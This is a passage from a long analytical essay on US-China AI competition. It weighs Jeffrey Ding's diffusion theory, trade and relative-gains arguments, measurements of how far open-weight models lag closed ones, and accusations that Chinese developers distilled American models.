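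A separate article by Ding, "The Diffusion Deficit" (2023), adds the case of the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The Soviets were among the leaders in electrical innovation, but by 1970 the United States had spread electricity more widely. Ding attributes this gap to the Soviet Union's lack of decentralised, market-based institutions, which helped new technologies spread quickly elsewhere.

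The book also contains a statistical test that covers many more countries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a journal roundtable in which five scholars review the book and Ding replies, describes its design. The test examines how countries' skill infrastructure in software engineering relates to the spread of computers. Ding uses it to argue that his theory holds beyond the great powers, but it covers only the step from training to adoption. The claim that adoption lets one great power overtake another still rests on the case studies.

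### Why Ding favours the United States

In a 2024 essay, Ding applied the theory to China and found an "AI implementation gap" between what Chinese laboratories could build and what Chinese businesses used (Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*). Much of the evidence concerns cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet, because many businesses get AI that way. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used the cloud, over twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started using data-based predictions to improve their business. China ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States.

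China was also short of AI practitioners, on whom Ding's theory depends. It produced more science and engineering graduates than the United States but had fewer than half as many practitioners, and many of its universities lacked the data and computing power to give students practical experience. From 2015 to 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with authors from both industry and academia as Chinese researchers did. Censorship was another obstacle. Draft rules in 2023 would have required developers to verify that their training data was true, which is nearly impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. The government later relaxed some of the rules.

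Most of these figures are old, and many measure how ready firms were for AI rather than how much they used it. A company that never moved its records to the cloud can still use a chatbot. The figures are good evidence that China started from a weaker position, but they can't show where it stands now.

Ding has kept his ranking since then. In December 2024, in EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he still called China a "fast follower". The release of DeepSeek's R1 a month later made that description seem less certain. But in April 2025, in Wang's interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (2025), he said that the United States remained better placed and that it was too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale. In 2026 he went further, telling UBS that the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" and that it would be very surprising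 if China led in diffusion. He thought DeepSeek showed that China had exceptional firms at the frontier, but he had never considered a lack of such firms its main problem. He also said that demand was weak because Chinese companies are less willing to pay for AI subscriptions.

Ding has become severely critical of American policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption as a bottleneck, which is close to his view. But he told the South China Morning Post that the administration had done far more to damage the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades than to help it. He worries most about restrictions on foreign students and cuts in support for universities and community colleges. During its contest with Japan, the United States could recruit software engineers from all over the world, and he fears it is giving up this advantage.

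Others agree that use decides the contest but put China ahead. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China "may already be years ahead" in deployment because its government treats AI as infrastructure and has pushed it into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding believes that such top-down direction works for projects like high-speed rail but not for general-purpose technologies, since small firms adopt those when it pays them to. Both could be partly right, because a government can order a port to automate much more easily than it can get a million small companies to change how they work. In Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics discussed in October 2026 why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume. People who accept Ding's theory can therefore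 agree on what to measure and still disagree about who is winning.

### A theory about overtaking

The contest between the United States and China is no less competitive on this account, because Ding set out to explain how one country overtakes another. In testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, Ding (2023) said his evidence concerned states' ability to exploit technological change and "maintain higher economic growth rates" than their rivals. Only one of two countries can grow faster than the other, even if both grow quickly. Ding added that his evidence had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security.

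Suppose two economies start at 100. The first spreads a new technology widely and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the second grows by 2 per cent. After 40 years the first has reached 326 and the second 221. The second country has more than doubled its output, but its rival's economy is now 48 per cent larger than its own. With output as a proxy for capability, the second country's payoff falls if the rivalry coefficient ψ from the first section is above about 0.53 and rises if it is lower.

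Ding's case studies are about changes in countries' ranking. Britain did not become poorer when the United States overtook it, but the theory does not explain how much of Britain's later growth came from American technology, or whether Britain would have done better with a less successful rival. Someone could accept everything Ding says about diffusion and still regard the competition as zero-sum. A government that drew this conclusion might try to slow its rival's adoption of AI as well as speed up its own.

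### How far three cases can carry the theory

Ding studied only three industrial revolutions, and he knew how they had turned out. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner objects that a government can make little use of the theory unless it can tell in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers have found ways to do this. One is to count how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. A study of job advertisements, which he cites in his 2024 essay, also found that machine learning was more likely to be general-purpose than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. His answer is reasonable for AI, because people already use it in so many fields.

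It is harder to know in advance which institutions will help. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify what effective skill infrastructure looks like rather than infer it from a country's success. He accepts that he hasn't done so, and says that skill infrastructure has kept the same function while its form has changed. His confidence in the American lead assumes that the universities and colleges that served the United States well in computing are also what AI requires, but they may not be if the form changes with every revolution.

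Japan is the most disputed case. David Kang, another reviewer, argues that it was never likely to catch up, because its population was far smaller than America's and its governments avoided economic reform. He contrasts it with China, which has four times America's population and so could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that he is interested in size and efficiency combined, and that Japan was a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its GDP per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American level and its total GDP reached 71 per cent. He puts China's total GDP today at around 65 per cent of America's, with a wider gap in efficiency than Japan had.

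Ding's two figures for Japan can't both use the same measure. He puts its population at about half of America's, so with 85 per cent of America's income per person it would produce only about 43 per cent of America's output. His figure of 71 per cent for output presumably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. Kang therefore has a point about size. But a small population or a general reluctance to reform would probably have held back all of Japan's industries, yet its information technology producers kept pace with their American counterparts. Ding's theory explains that pattern better.

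### Will AI spread more slowly than it improves?

The long delay between invention and payoff is central to Ding's theory, and AI may shorten it. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million code submissions from 200,000 developers on GitHub. By December 2024, about two years after the release of ChatGPT, AI was writing an estimated 30.1 per cent of the functions from American contributors. The figure was 24.3 per cent for Germany, 21.6 per cent for India and 11.7 per cent for China.

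Electricity spread more slowly, since factories had to install new machinery to use it. The ranking also supports Ding's view of the two countries, although Chinese programmers on an American site may not be typical. But programming is unusually easy to change, because the work is already digital and a programmer can adopt a new tool in an afternoon. The study shows that AI can spread quickly through one occupation, but hospitals and building firms have more to reorganise.

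Ding would also want to know how seriously people use the technology. In 2024 he cited a six-country survey in which 7 per cent of Americans used ChatGPT daily and many people across the six countries had tried such tools only once or twice. Use has grown a lot since then. He now puts little trust in surveys where most firms claim to be "using AI". He prefers to look at job advertisements and at how many tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) each industry pays for.

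If AI spreads in years rather than decades, a lead in models becomes more valuable. A seven-month lag is about 1.5 per cent of a 40-year diffusion period, but nearly 12 per cent of a five-year one. The contest to build the best models and the contest to spread AI widely would then be less distinct than Ding suggests.

AI could also break the historical pattern by helping to invent its successors, which electricity never did. In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen raise a related possibility, asking whether AI is unique because it replaces workers so quickly that its "self-replication" becomes the main driver of its spread. Ding's reply addresses politics, Japan and his theory's usefulness to governments, but not this question.

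Automated AI research is probably the most serious challenge to Ding's view. He assumes that rivals can learn about a technology while the leader is still working out how to use it. That assumption would fail if automated research let the leader improve its models faster than anyone could copy them, although how long a lead in models lasts is a separate question. AI could also make skill infrastructure less important. Ding counts the engineers who can fit a model into a company's work, but if AI agents could do that job themselves, a country with few such engineers could catch up, provided it had enough computing power. The United States might still lead in that case, but its lead would come from its computing power rather than from the engineers its colleges train.

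Some delays would remain even then. Firms need usable records and permission from regulators, and customers have to trust the results. Ding told UBS that safety fears had slowed the spread of nuclear power, and that a single conspicuous AI accident could set adoption back by years. More capable models won't necessarily remove this obstacle and could make it worse.

### Wide use still needs good models

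Ding's typical AI engineer begins with an open-weight model, which assumes that developers will keep publishing good ones. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop releasing the weights of its most powerful models. Firms could still use older open models for many everyday tasks, but they would depend on the developers of closed models for work that needs the latest abilities. Invention and diffusion would then be harder to separate than they were with machine tools.

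Some analysts therefore see AI competition as several contests. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five, including races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to bring it into national security organisations. Chorzempa distinguishes three, for frontier capabilities, diffusion at home and diffusion abroad. On either view, reaching the frontier first helps but is not enough on its own.

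Access to chips causes a similar problem. Ding criticises American export controls because he thinks they come from the leading-sector habit of trying to monopolise innovation. Yet he also told Wang that many Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips to run AI models as well as to train them. If so, the controls make it harder for China to use AI widely as well as to invent it. An American official could accept Ding's theory in full and support the controls because they limit China's use of AI.

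## If deployment decides, do both sides gain?

People who agree that deployment matters most disagree about whether one country has to lose. In their Stimson Center essay, Lisa Klaassen and Broderick McDonald criticise Western leaders for treating AI as a zero-sum sprint to build the best model, then explain how the West can win the deployment race instead. Others who put deployment first think that the United States and China could both gain.

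### The contest for markets

Brad Smith of Microsoft made the case for a contest in *Winning the AI Race*, his written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 (Smith, 2025). He wanted the United States to win an innovation race by building data centres, expanding the electricity grid and paying for basic research, and a diffusion race by getting Americans to use AI at work, in schools and in government. He also wanted the country to export its AI to friendly countries before China does.

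The two countries compete directly only over exports, although Smith talks about winning throughout. In one of his examples of diffusion at home, staff at the Texas Department of Transportation tried an AI assistant for six weeks and reported saving an average of 12 hours a week on routine tasks. Those savings took nothing away from China. But when an American and a Chinese company bid to build the same foreign data centre, only one gets the contract.

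Smith expects "the fastest first mover" to win the export race because of network effects, meaning that a product becomes more useful as more people use it. His precedent is telecoms equipment, where Western companies such as Lucent and Ericsson led until Huawei, helped by Chinese government subsidies, outsold them across much of the developing world. Huawei's equipment became the core of many national networks, and by 2020 the US government saw it as a security problem. Smith thinks China is starting to do the same with subsidised chips and local data centres, and that a country that standardises on a Chinese platform will probably stay with it.

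But Huawei took the market from companies whose products had already defined international standards, so the case suggests that a cheaper latecomer can overcome an early lead. Smith also had a commercial interest. Microsoft was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and he used his testimony to oppose caps on chip exports to places like Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates.

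In *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) explain how the United States could build the most advanced systems and still lose. They describe the frontier as a premium segment with few customers. Most buyers want something affordable that works in their own language and on limited infrastructure. Competitors can watch what frontier models do, copy enough of it and sell the result cheaply. If these cheaper products spread, they will shape developers' habits, data standards and government purchasing, and it will be harder for customers to leave.

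Muhaj and Kennedy therefore want American companies to offer mid-priced products, including secure open-weight models, with government finance for buyers who lack capital. They would also give local firms a share of the work so they have a reason to stay with American suppliers. Under this plan, the buyer gets AI, its software companies get business, and the rival supplier loses the market.

### How winning customers can shut out a rival

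In a growing market, both suppliers can increase their sales even as one loses share. The rivalry is more serious if winning customers now helps one supplier keep the other from winning customers later.

Switching costs can have this effect. Suppose a hospital has connected an AI service to its records and trained its staff to use it. If moving to another service would cost $100,000 and save $20,000 a year, the hospital would need five years to recover the expense and may decide not to switch. Changing only the underlying model can be much easier. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's essay for the Asia Society, cites data from the coding tool Cursor showing that its most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower also moved from Qwen to Gemma without much trouble.

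Technical standards can shut out rivals when one supplier controls them. If programmers have written their software for one company's chips, a competitor has to imitate those chips or persuade the programmers to rewrite it. A standard that everyone can use helps rivals compete, because customers can change suppliers without rebuilding their systems.

Economies of scale matter because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion on training and have 100 million paying customers, or $10 per customer. If 50 million customers switch from one developer to the other, the training cost per customer falls to $6.67 for the winner and rises to $20 for the loser, which then has less to spend on its next model. Smith describes a similar "flywheel", in which customers' purchases pay for more infrastructure. The effect is weaker for open-weight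 models, since people who run a downloaded model themselves usually pay the developer nothing.

Use can also generate data. Requests and complaints show a developer where its model fails, and fixing the failures attracts more users. This works best when the developer runs the service. Graylin points out that Chinese labs can't see in detail how people use models hosted on their own machines or by other countries' cloud companies. A Chinese open model could spread across the world without giving its developer this advantage.

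The case for a rivalrous market is therefore stronger for data centres and closed services than for downloaded models, even though downloaded models worry Muhaj and Kennedy most.

### Why both might gain

Graylin, who has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, thinks Washington has misunderstood what kind of competition it is in. He distinguishes four:

| Type | How it works | Graylin's view of AI |
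|---|---|---|
| Simple race | The first to reach a benchmark wins | The lead changes monthly and confers no lasting advantage |
| Arms race | Each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny technology to the other | AI spreads too widely and changes too fast to contain |
| Innovation race | Many rounds, with many winners | It includes robotics, AI agents and clean energy |
| Platform race | No end point, and the outcome depends on who adopts which ecosystem | It includes open models, cloud services and developer communities |

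In his view, the United States is investing in a simple race and an arms race, while China increasingly competes on innovation and platforms, where several countries can do well.

However, the platform race is the same contest that Smith wants America to win. Graylin is right that it has no finish line, but one supplier can still dominate it for decades. Whether several platforms survive depends on how strong switching costs and economies of scale turn out to be. The monthly changes at Cursor are evidence about only one group of customers, who can switch easily.

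He also compares the commercial competition to a stag hunt, in which the United States chases the stag, superintelligence, on its own. China hunts hares, by which he means practical uses of AI in factories, hospitals and developing countries. In the usual version of the game, a hunter can catch a hare without help, and it makes no difference how many the other hunter catches. That fits the use of AI at home quite well, but it fits exports less well because both countries may be competing for the same customers.

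One country's progress could help the other in several ways, most simply by lowering prices. Graylin writes that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. An American company that switches to one of them can keep the savings or pass them on to its customers.

Research also crosses borders. Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with their models, and Graylin expects American developers to absorb the advances so quickly that Chinese labs become "subsidiary development arms" for them. Cursor has already built a coding model, Composer 2, by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Diplomat's *The AI Superpower Rivalry* cites a Georgetown University database that lists 47,715 AI articles co-written by American and Chinese researchers, compared with 18,400 by American and British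 researchers. But this collaboration is declining, and the American government has tried to restrict it.

Customers gain when several suppliers compete. The Diplomat reports that Ford was exploring models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek for work such as turning sketches into 3D designs. A carmaker with three suppliers can bargain over the price and doesn't have to depend on any one of them. The developers may earn less, so part of the customer's gain is a loss to American and Chinese AI companies.

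Finally, many productivity gains don't affect the rival. A Chinese hospital that reads scans faster doesn't slow an American one. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who has written with Graylin, complains in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American policymakers almost never acknowledge such benefits. He expects most Chinese deployments to serve consumers and businesses, for example by improving health care, and to have no military connection.

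Most of Triolo's essay is about the damage from trying to stop China. He estimates that American export controls cost chip companies and their suppliers, including Nvidia, ASML and Samsung, hundreds of billions of dollars. He also expected China's retaliatory bans on critical minerals to interrupt electric vehicle production. If he is right, fighting over AI is negative-sum, but deploying it isn't necessarily positive-sum, and he doesn't estimate how large the shared gains would be. Even civilian uses of AI can worry a government that fears its rival, because a country that grows richer through better hospitals and factories can also afford more weapons.

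### When states care who gains more

Scholars of international relations have argued about this since the 1980s. Liberal institutionalists held that states can cooperate for mutual benefit even without a world government, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can build institutions that discourage cheating. The realist political scientist Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that the institutionalists had misunderstood the obstacle to cooperation, because states worry both about being cheated and about their partners gaining more than they do.

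A state that cares only about relative gains (ψ = 1 in the first section's formula) sees every interaction as zero-sum, as The Open University's *China and the USA* explains. Grieco expects states to think this way because they want to survive. In a passage The Open University quotes, he calls them "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities".

Even then, it matters how a government measures its position. Ding puts China's output at about 65 per cent of America's. If American output is 100 and AI adds 10 to each economy, the gap remains 35, but China's output rises to 68 per cent of America's. A government that watches the gap would see no change in its relative position, while one that watches the ratio would think China had gained.

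Graylin argues that the United States and China can address mistrust because they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can begin by cooperating and then respond in kind. Repetition helps discourage cheating but does little to ease concern about relative gains. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller explains that a simple repeated game can show that cooperation is worthwhile in the long run, but gives liberals no grounds for dismissing the realists' concern. A side that falls a little further behind in every round will grow more anxious as the rounds continue.

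Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that the problem generally becomes less serious as the number of states increases. Suppose a deal would give state A a gain of 3 and state B a gain of 5, and that each state compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others. If A and B are the only states, A ends up 2 behind and refuses. With nine more states that gain nothing, the others' average gain is only 0.5, so A comes out 2.5 ahead and accepts. A must also consider that B might make the deal with someone else. Smith used this reasoning when he warned the Senate that countries facing American limits on chips might turn to other suppliers, to China's benefit.

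This is less reassuring if Washington and Beijing mostly compare themselves with each other. If A ignores the nine bystanders and looks only at B, it is 2 behind again. Snidal accepted that relative gains may still affect cooperation when a few states are much more important than the rest. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, goes further and argues that the usual analysis of larger numbers of states depends on two hidden, inaccurate assumptions.

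Robert Powell, also writing in 1991, argued that a state that cares only about its own welfare will still care about relative gains if a rival could use its larger gain to attack. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a state can spend the proceeds of trade on schools and health care or on military technology, so its partner may prefer no trade to a very unequal deal.

Suppose a deal gives A 2 and B 10, and B could use its gain to build an army and take 4 from A. If B would lose 6 in the war, it has no reason to fight, and A can safely accept the deal. If B would lose only 1, it attacks, and A ends up 2 worse off than if it had refused. A's preferences are the same in both cases, so whether A should accept depends on how much B would lose in a war.

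Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China so destructive that, on Powell's reasoning, neither should be very alarmed if the other gains more from ordinary commercial AI. They would have more reason for alarm if AI made it possible to attack without provoking retaliation. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other reasons for states to care about relative gains. In this case, a government might fear economic pressure from a stronger rival even if it did not expect a war.

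### When a rival's progress makes a country poorer

So far, deployment has raised income in both countries, and the dispute has been over whether their governments would be satisfied with that. But one country's technical progress can sometimes reduce the other's income.

Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, showed this with an imaginary United States of 100 workers and an imaginary China of 1,000. Both countries produce the same two goods, and their people spend half their income on each. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 of good 2. A Chinese worker can make 0.05 of good 1 or 0.2 of good 2. Samuelson measures a country's income by multiplying the quantities of the two goods it consumes and taking the square root.

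Without trade, each country divides its workers equally between the goods. The Americans make 100 units of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so their income is √(100 × 25) = 50, or 0.5 per worker. With trade, they make only good 1 and the Chinese make only good 2. Each country produces 200 units and trades 100 of them for 100 units of the other good. Both now consume 100 units of each good, which doubles American income to 1 per worker.

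Samuelson then considers two improvements in Chinese technology. In the first, Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which they already export. Good 2 becomes cheaper, and Americans can buy 400 units of it instead of 100. In the second, Chinese workers become 16 times as productive in good 1, which America exports. They can now make 0.8 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2, the same four-to-one ratio as Americans. Neither country has any reason to specialise, so trade stops and American income returns to its level before trade.

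| | US income per worker | Chinese income per worker | US share of joint income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Trade | 1.0 | 0.10 | 50% |
| China improves at its own export | 2.0 | 0.20 | 50% |
| China improves at America's export | 0.5 | 0.20 | 20% |

China gains the same amount from either improvement, but American income doubles in one case and halves in the other. Even when American income halves, the result isn't zero-sum, because America loses 50 while China gains 100, raising their joint income from 200 to 250. The United States is also no worse off than it would be without trade.

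China's use of AI could leave Americans better or worse off. If Chinese factories use it to lower the cost of goods that Americans already import, both countries gain. If it helps Chinese companies replace the software and cloud services that America sells abroad, Americans could lose some of their gains from trade. To tell which is happening, one would have to know which industries AI is changing, not just how much of it China uses.

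Samuelson called his example "overdramatic" and did not think it justified protection. A country that responds by blocking imports gives up even more of the gains from trade. Cheng and Zhang (2017) extended the example to three goods in *Can productivity progress in China hurt the US?*. They agreed that one country's progress can hurt another, but found the loss less permanent than Samuelson's example suggests.

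Julian di Giovanni, Andrei Levchenko and Jing Zhang tested the idea using productivity estimates for 75 countries, as Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014) describes. They simulated one future in which all Chinese industries improved at the same rate, and another in which each ended up equally far behind the world's best. Most countries, including the United States, gained more from the second, although Samuelson's argument suggests it would be worse for Americans because China's strengths would come to resemble theirs. China's existing strengths were common around the world, so catching up in this way made China less like the average country. The simulation predates today's AI, but it is good evidence that the harm Samuelson described is not the normal result of Chinese growth.

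Ralph Gomory and William Baumol worried more about nearly equal rivals. The introduction to their book *Global Trade and Conflicting National Interests*, reprinted in Sha and Hughes's *New Thinking in International Trade*, argues that a rich country benefits when a very poor trading partner develops, but only up to a point. Past that point, which usually comes while the partner is still much poorer, the rich country begins to lose as the partner acquires more industries. They concluded that the United States gained from progress in India or Indonesia but should try to stay as far ahead as possible of France, Germany and Japan.

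This happens partly because some industries are very expensive to enter. A new carmaker needs large factories and a network of dealers before it can compete, so a country that gets a car industry, perhaps by accident, tends to keep it. Many ways of dividing industries among countries are therefore stable, and the division that is best for one country tends to be poor for its trading partner. Countries can also learn to do what others do well, which makes more such outcomes possible even where entry is cheap.

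Advanced chipmaking and frontier model training resemble these industries with high entry costs, but adapting an open-weight model to run a warehouse, which a small company can do, does not. Gomory and Baumol's argument therefore gives governments more reason to compete over who supplies AI than over who uses it. The argument was also controversial as a description of the real world. At a 2006 conference that Sha and Hughes document, the economist Phillip Swagel accepted Samuelson's theory but said that China's rise had in practice benefited American consumers through lower prices. Some participants doubted that such conflicts of interest existed, while others thought the United States was already losing from them.

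### Income, share and coercive power

Whether deployment is zero-sum depends on what each country wants from it. If both want higher absolute income, both can usually get it, because using AI at home adds output without taking any from the rival. Conflict is most likely when both want to export the same thing and cheaper imports don't make up for the lost sales. The contest is zero-sum only if the two sides' gains and losses cancel out, as when they compete for a fixed amount of profit in a third country's market. The gains and losses no longer cancel out if that market grows or the lower price helps one of them elsewhere.

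If the United States or China wants a larger share of the two countries' joint income, the contest is zero-sum however useful AI turns out to be, because the two shares must add up to 100 per cent. Both countries could still increase their shares of world income by growing faster than other countries.

Coercive power is the ability to make another country do something by threatening to harm it. If AI increases either China's or the United States' power to coerce the other, it reduces the other's security by roughly as much. A small advantage in income can matter here if the richer side can turn it into weapons it could use without suffering too much in return, or into economic pressure the other could not withstand.

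Power over third countries works differently. A supplier has leverage over a customer if it can cut off something the customer can't quickly replace. When a Chinese supplier enters a market that an American company used to have to itself, the American company loses leverage, but the Chinese supplier doesn't necessarily gain any. If the customer can easily switch between the two, neither has much leverage over it. China gains the leverage America loses only if the customer switches entirely to the Chinese supplier and then can't quickly replace it.

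## How long a lead in models lasts

If a rival can match the best model within a few months, building it first brings little lasting advantage, and the country that makes better use of good models should come out ahead. But if the gap between the leader's models and its rivals' grows every year, the advantage will go to whoever builds the best models.

Most comparisons of public models put the lag between two and seven months, with no clear long-term trend. But AI systems now help build their successors, which could make past lags a poor guide to future ones.

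### Counting the days

On 3 December 2026, Raschka compared open-weight models with publicly available closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He took an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and counted the days from when a closed model first reached that score to the release of the open model's weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out |
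|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 days |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi in the 29 days since its release. The leading American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

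The lag rises by a day every day, then drops when a better open model appears. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on 27 July. If no other open model had passed it, it would have been 194 days behind on 3 November, the day before K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 days. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a much shorter lag than averaging over every day.

A lag in days also differs from a gap in ability, because the lag would keep growing even if the leader stopped improving, as long as the follower stayed below the leader's level. Raschka's scores show the gap in ability on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337 and Ergo with 323.

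### China's lag and the open models' lag

The seven-month Chinese lag that Mahmood gave Congress comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and measures how long it has been since the best American score was no more than one point above it. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The longest gap was the time it took a Chinese model to pass OpenAI's GPT-4.

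In a later comparison of open-weight and closed models, covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months, but it used a looser rule than before. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months.

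The choice of rule can change the measured lag, as it does for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Released in April 2026, the model scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which dates from November 2025. By the strict rule, it was at least five months behind. But each score is uncertain by several points, so under the forgiving rule the two might count as level, which would make the lag shorter.

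The gap between American and Chinese models has usually looked like the gap between closed and open models, because the best American models are closed and nearly all leading Chinese ones are open-weight, but the two gaps are separate. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American open model, although the United States leads overall. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, as Fedasiuk expects, open models would fall further behind closed ones even if China fell no further behind the United States. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, but China would be no better at building models.

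### How the choice of test changes the answer

In September 2026, Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* put the lag of open models behind closed ones at 4.4 months. The calculation uses data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. When the best closed model can manage a 12-hour task, the best open one can manage a task of about seven hours.

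Mozilla also found that the task length of open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But a similar forecast has already failed. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in an Artificial Analysis index and projected that the open-closed gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka, using a related index, found a lag of 93 days.

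Dborin doubted the forecast and repeated the analysis on 18 measures. The average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. In coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other tests the gap had grown moderately. Whether an index shows open models catching up or falling further behind can therefore depend on how much weight it gives coding.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, object to comparing models over several years with a single set of benchmarks. A benchmark stops separating models once most of them score well. The report therefore divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different tests for each. A frontier company jumps ahead at the start of an era, then others work out what it did and close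 the gap. With each new era, the time open models took to catch up with the era's first closed model halved.

On this account, the frontier company's advantage is largest just after it finds a new way to make models useful, and an average over several years hides those peaks. But the pattern rests on only two halvings across three eras, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste".

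Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, it released scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Someone who counted wins on that list could conclude that China had already caught up with OpenAI.

American companies present their models favourably too. SPAR (2026), a research programme, found that developers' reported scores were on average five percentage points higher than independent results, with no significant difference between Chinese and American developers. It also found that the measured China-US gap varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

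A single number for the lag is therefore a poor guide to the gap in a particular use. In Mozilla's comparison, K3 led when developers judged website code without knowing which model had written it. In professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, a gap at which judges would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time.

### What public scores miss

Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. If an American company has a model for three months before the public does, its lead over a rival that doesn't hold models back is three months longer than the gap between their release dates. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the effect on the China-US gap depends on which side holds them back longer.

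Leaving out unreleased models can also change how fast progress appears to be. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with the model Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Epoch has another reason to suspect that its open-closed figure is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. A customer with an unusual problem might therefore find a bigger difference than the index shows.

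Reliability matters more as tasks get longer. If a job has 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish the job 61 per cent of the time, but one that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will finish it only 22 per cent of the time. A test of single steps would show only a two-point difference between them. Mozilla's measure does use long tasks, but most companies would not leave a model unsupervised if it succeeded half the time.

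In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

### Copying from the leader

A lag of a few months would mean less if followers could keep up only by copying. American companies say that Chinese developers copy through distillation, opening fraudulent accounts, sending an American model huge numbers of requests and training their own models on the answers.

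OpenAI made this accusation to Congress in February 2026, naming DeepSeek among others. Mahmood told the same committee that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that the Chinese company MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. In July the White House's science and technology director said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

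DeepSeek has denied part of this, telling reviewers for *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although the model underlying R1 had trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. Mahmood cites as evidence that this underlying model often identified itself as ChatGPT. Deliberate copying could explain that, but so could DeepSeek's account, since people have posted many of ChatGPT's answers online.

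Anthropic's figures are more specific, because the company can see who uses its service. But a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a rival's model gained from them, and the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Mahmood concedes that the effect on Chinese progress is hard to estimate.

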